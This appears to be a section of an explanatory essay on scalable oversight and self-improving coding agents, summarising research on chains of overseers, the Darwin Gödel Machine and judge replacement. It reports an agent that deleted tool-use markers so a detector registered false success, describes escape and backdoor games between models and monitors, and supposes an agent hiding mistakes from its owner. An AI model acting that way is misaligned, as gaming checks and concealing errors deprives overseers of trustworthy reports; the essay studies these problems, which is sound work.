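For errors to shrink, each successor must also remove more error than it adds. Suppose each one removes a fifth of the error it inherits and adds one unit of its own. If the first agent has 20 units of error, its successor has 17, the next has 14.6, and the error eventually settles at 5. So even a chain that corrects itself may never get rid of all its errors. If each successor instead magnifies the error it inherits by a tenth before adding its own unit, the error goes from 20 to 23 to 26.3 and keeps growing.

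Christiano's argument is informal, and it assumes that the wish for correction survives each handover. A program that is mistaken about vegetables still accepts correction, but it may stop doing so if it is mistaken about what counts as correction. For example, if its goal is only that the owner reports no mistakes, it can hide them from her. The argument also assumes that the overseer can recognise the mistakes that matter, or that the agent can work out what she would say about them, and that correction comes before the agent does something irreversible. If these assumptions fail, the agent may make its successors worse while sincerely trying to improve them.

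### When several overseers do better than one

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how well a chain of overseers would work. They first measured single steps, with language models playing four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer by talking and voting.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers.
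- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

In the chain Engels and colleagues describe, a trusted overseer checks a somewhat stronger system, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and with the best number of steps, they estimated the chance of success at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Larger gaps generally made success less likely. The Debate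 figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more chances to fail. For example, assume that an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage against an equally capable opponent, that the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and that both sides' skill at the game rises point for point with their general ability. Overseeing the target in one step then succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 50% of the time, and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time, the highest overall rate for any number of steps. With ten steps, the overall rate is 23%.

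If an overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent, adding steps lowers the chance of success. For a target 400 points ahead, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed less than 6% of the time. A chain therefore helps only when the overseer's advantage is large enough.

That advantage can change as both sides improve. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, mostly because more of their backdoors worked. Stronger models were no better at hiding a working backdoor.

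Engels and colleagues multiplied the results for single steps instead of running a whole chain. This assumes that failures at different steps are independent, and they acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors better or worse.

Dependence between overseers can even help the chain as defined. If the four overseers in the example always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. But a later overseer would then never catch what an earlier one missed.

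Suppose two judges inspect each successor, and each judge misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, 1% of bad successors get past both judges. That share rises to 5.5% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 10% if one judge is a copy of the other. Later judges can repair earlier mistakes only if they tend to make different ones, but an overseer that trains its successor is likely to pass on its blind spots.

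### Tests instead of proofs

Programs that rewrite themselves provide some evidence about longer chains. The Gödel machine would require a proof before each rewrite, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent examines records of its test results, then proposes and makes a change to its own code, producing a new agent. The researchers then test the new agent on coding problems and archive it if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

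Over 80 rounds, the best score on a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Keeping the weaker agents was important because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A judge that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor system described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), goes further and chooses which agents to develop based on how well all their descendants perform. Under this rule, an agent that solves 40% of its problems might be a better parent than one that solves 45%.

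Zhang and colleagues also tested the agents on problems that weren't used to develop them. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The one developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. So the improvements were not all specific to one set of tests, though the second gain is small.

Sakana AI, a company involved in the project, reported a smaller experiment that went less well. Researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they hadn't used, and the score depended on markers that the system recorded when a tool ran. One agent removed the markers, so the detector registered success although the problem remained. This agent interfered with the measurement, which the updates in the six-task example did not do. The researchers could at least trace the change through the archive.

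### When the method of improvement stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved partly because each new agent could modify itself. When the original agent made all the modifications instead, the early gains soon tapered off.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general problem with methods of improvement that people design and then leave fixed. A method that works in one field may fail in another. For instance, training a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers works only where there is some way to tell which answers are correct. A method can also become less useful as the agent improves. If the agent's ability to produce solutions outgrows its ability to evaluate them, checking its own work helps less and less.

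They propose that agents assess their own abilities, decide what and how to learn, and revise those decisions. One of their examples is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that chooses its own next task. It did better than a version that followed an expert's curriculum, although its method of learning new skills stayed the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine also had a fixed procedure for choosing parents and maintaining its archive, yet it improved for 80 rounds. A partly fixed process may therefore keep improving for some time, even if it eventually stalls.

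*Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by letting an agent rewrite the part of itself that produces future modifications. This removes one source of stagnation, but some fixed parts also serve as checks. An agent that could also rewrite its judge might do what the agent with the missing markers did.

### Replacing the judge

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which both the agents and their judges change. One judge stays fixed for a period and scores the agents while the system develops possible replacements. A replacement takes over only if it does better than the current judge on a separate set of examples with human grades or objective answers. The system then discards the scores that depended on the old judge and starts the next period.

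If every candidate judge's measured score is within *η* of its score on the full set, a replacement can be at most 2*η* worse than the judge it replaces. If *η* is one percentage point, ten replacements could lower the score by up to 20 points. Testing every candidate on the full set prevents this decline, to the extent that the set measures the right thing.

The best agent scored 82.1% on coding tasks that the search had not used, compared with 75.0% when the judges stayed fixed. Tests could confirm these results. The evidence is weaker for mathematical proofs, which three AI graders marked out of 7. The new system averaged 4.33 and a proof-writing program designed by people averaged 4.07, a difference well within the margin of error. One of the graders came from the same search as the new system. Without that grader, the new system averaged 4.03 and the human-designed program 4.08, so the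 apparent lead may only reflect a preference that the writer and grader both acquired during the search.

Scientific papers raised a similar problem. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for a writer developed with a fixed reviewer. Finding the best writer took about five times as much computation as developing the comparison writer, but finding another writer, with 38.8% of its papers accepted, took hardly more. No human reviewers read the papers.

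A reviewer from the comparison system also accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted around 30% of both kinds and judged 80% of the human papers correctly. But equal rates are correct only if the two sets of papers are equally good, and no person had graded the AI-written ones. The reviewer had also become too strict about the human papers, since the original decisions had accepted half of them. The new reward may have corrected the bias, or it may have replaced one error with another.

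### Checks from outside the chain

Chains that rely only on their own output have mostly done badly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review evidence that language models that criticise and revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers are right, revision often makes their reasoning worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also produce less varied output with each generation, a decline known as model collapse.

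An outside check can limit the damage even if it is too slow to use at every step. Suppose each update lowers the true score by one point while raising the proxy score. If someone measures the true score after every ten updates and restores the last good version when the score has fallen, the loss never exceeds ten points. Without that check, a hundred updates would lose a hundred points. The check works only if its errors differ from those of the judge inside the chain, and if the agents can't influence it.

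Some checks still work however capable the agents become. If two chess engines play a thousand games, anyone who knows the rules can count the wins. But a fixed set of human grades covers only work that people were able to grade. A chain of evaluators might improve steadily on that work and then move on to questions that nobody can grade, such as whether a punishment is just. From then on, the evaluators can check one another, but their agreement may only show that they inherited the same mistake.
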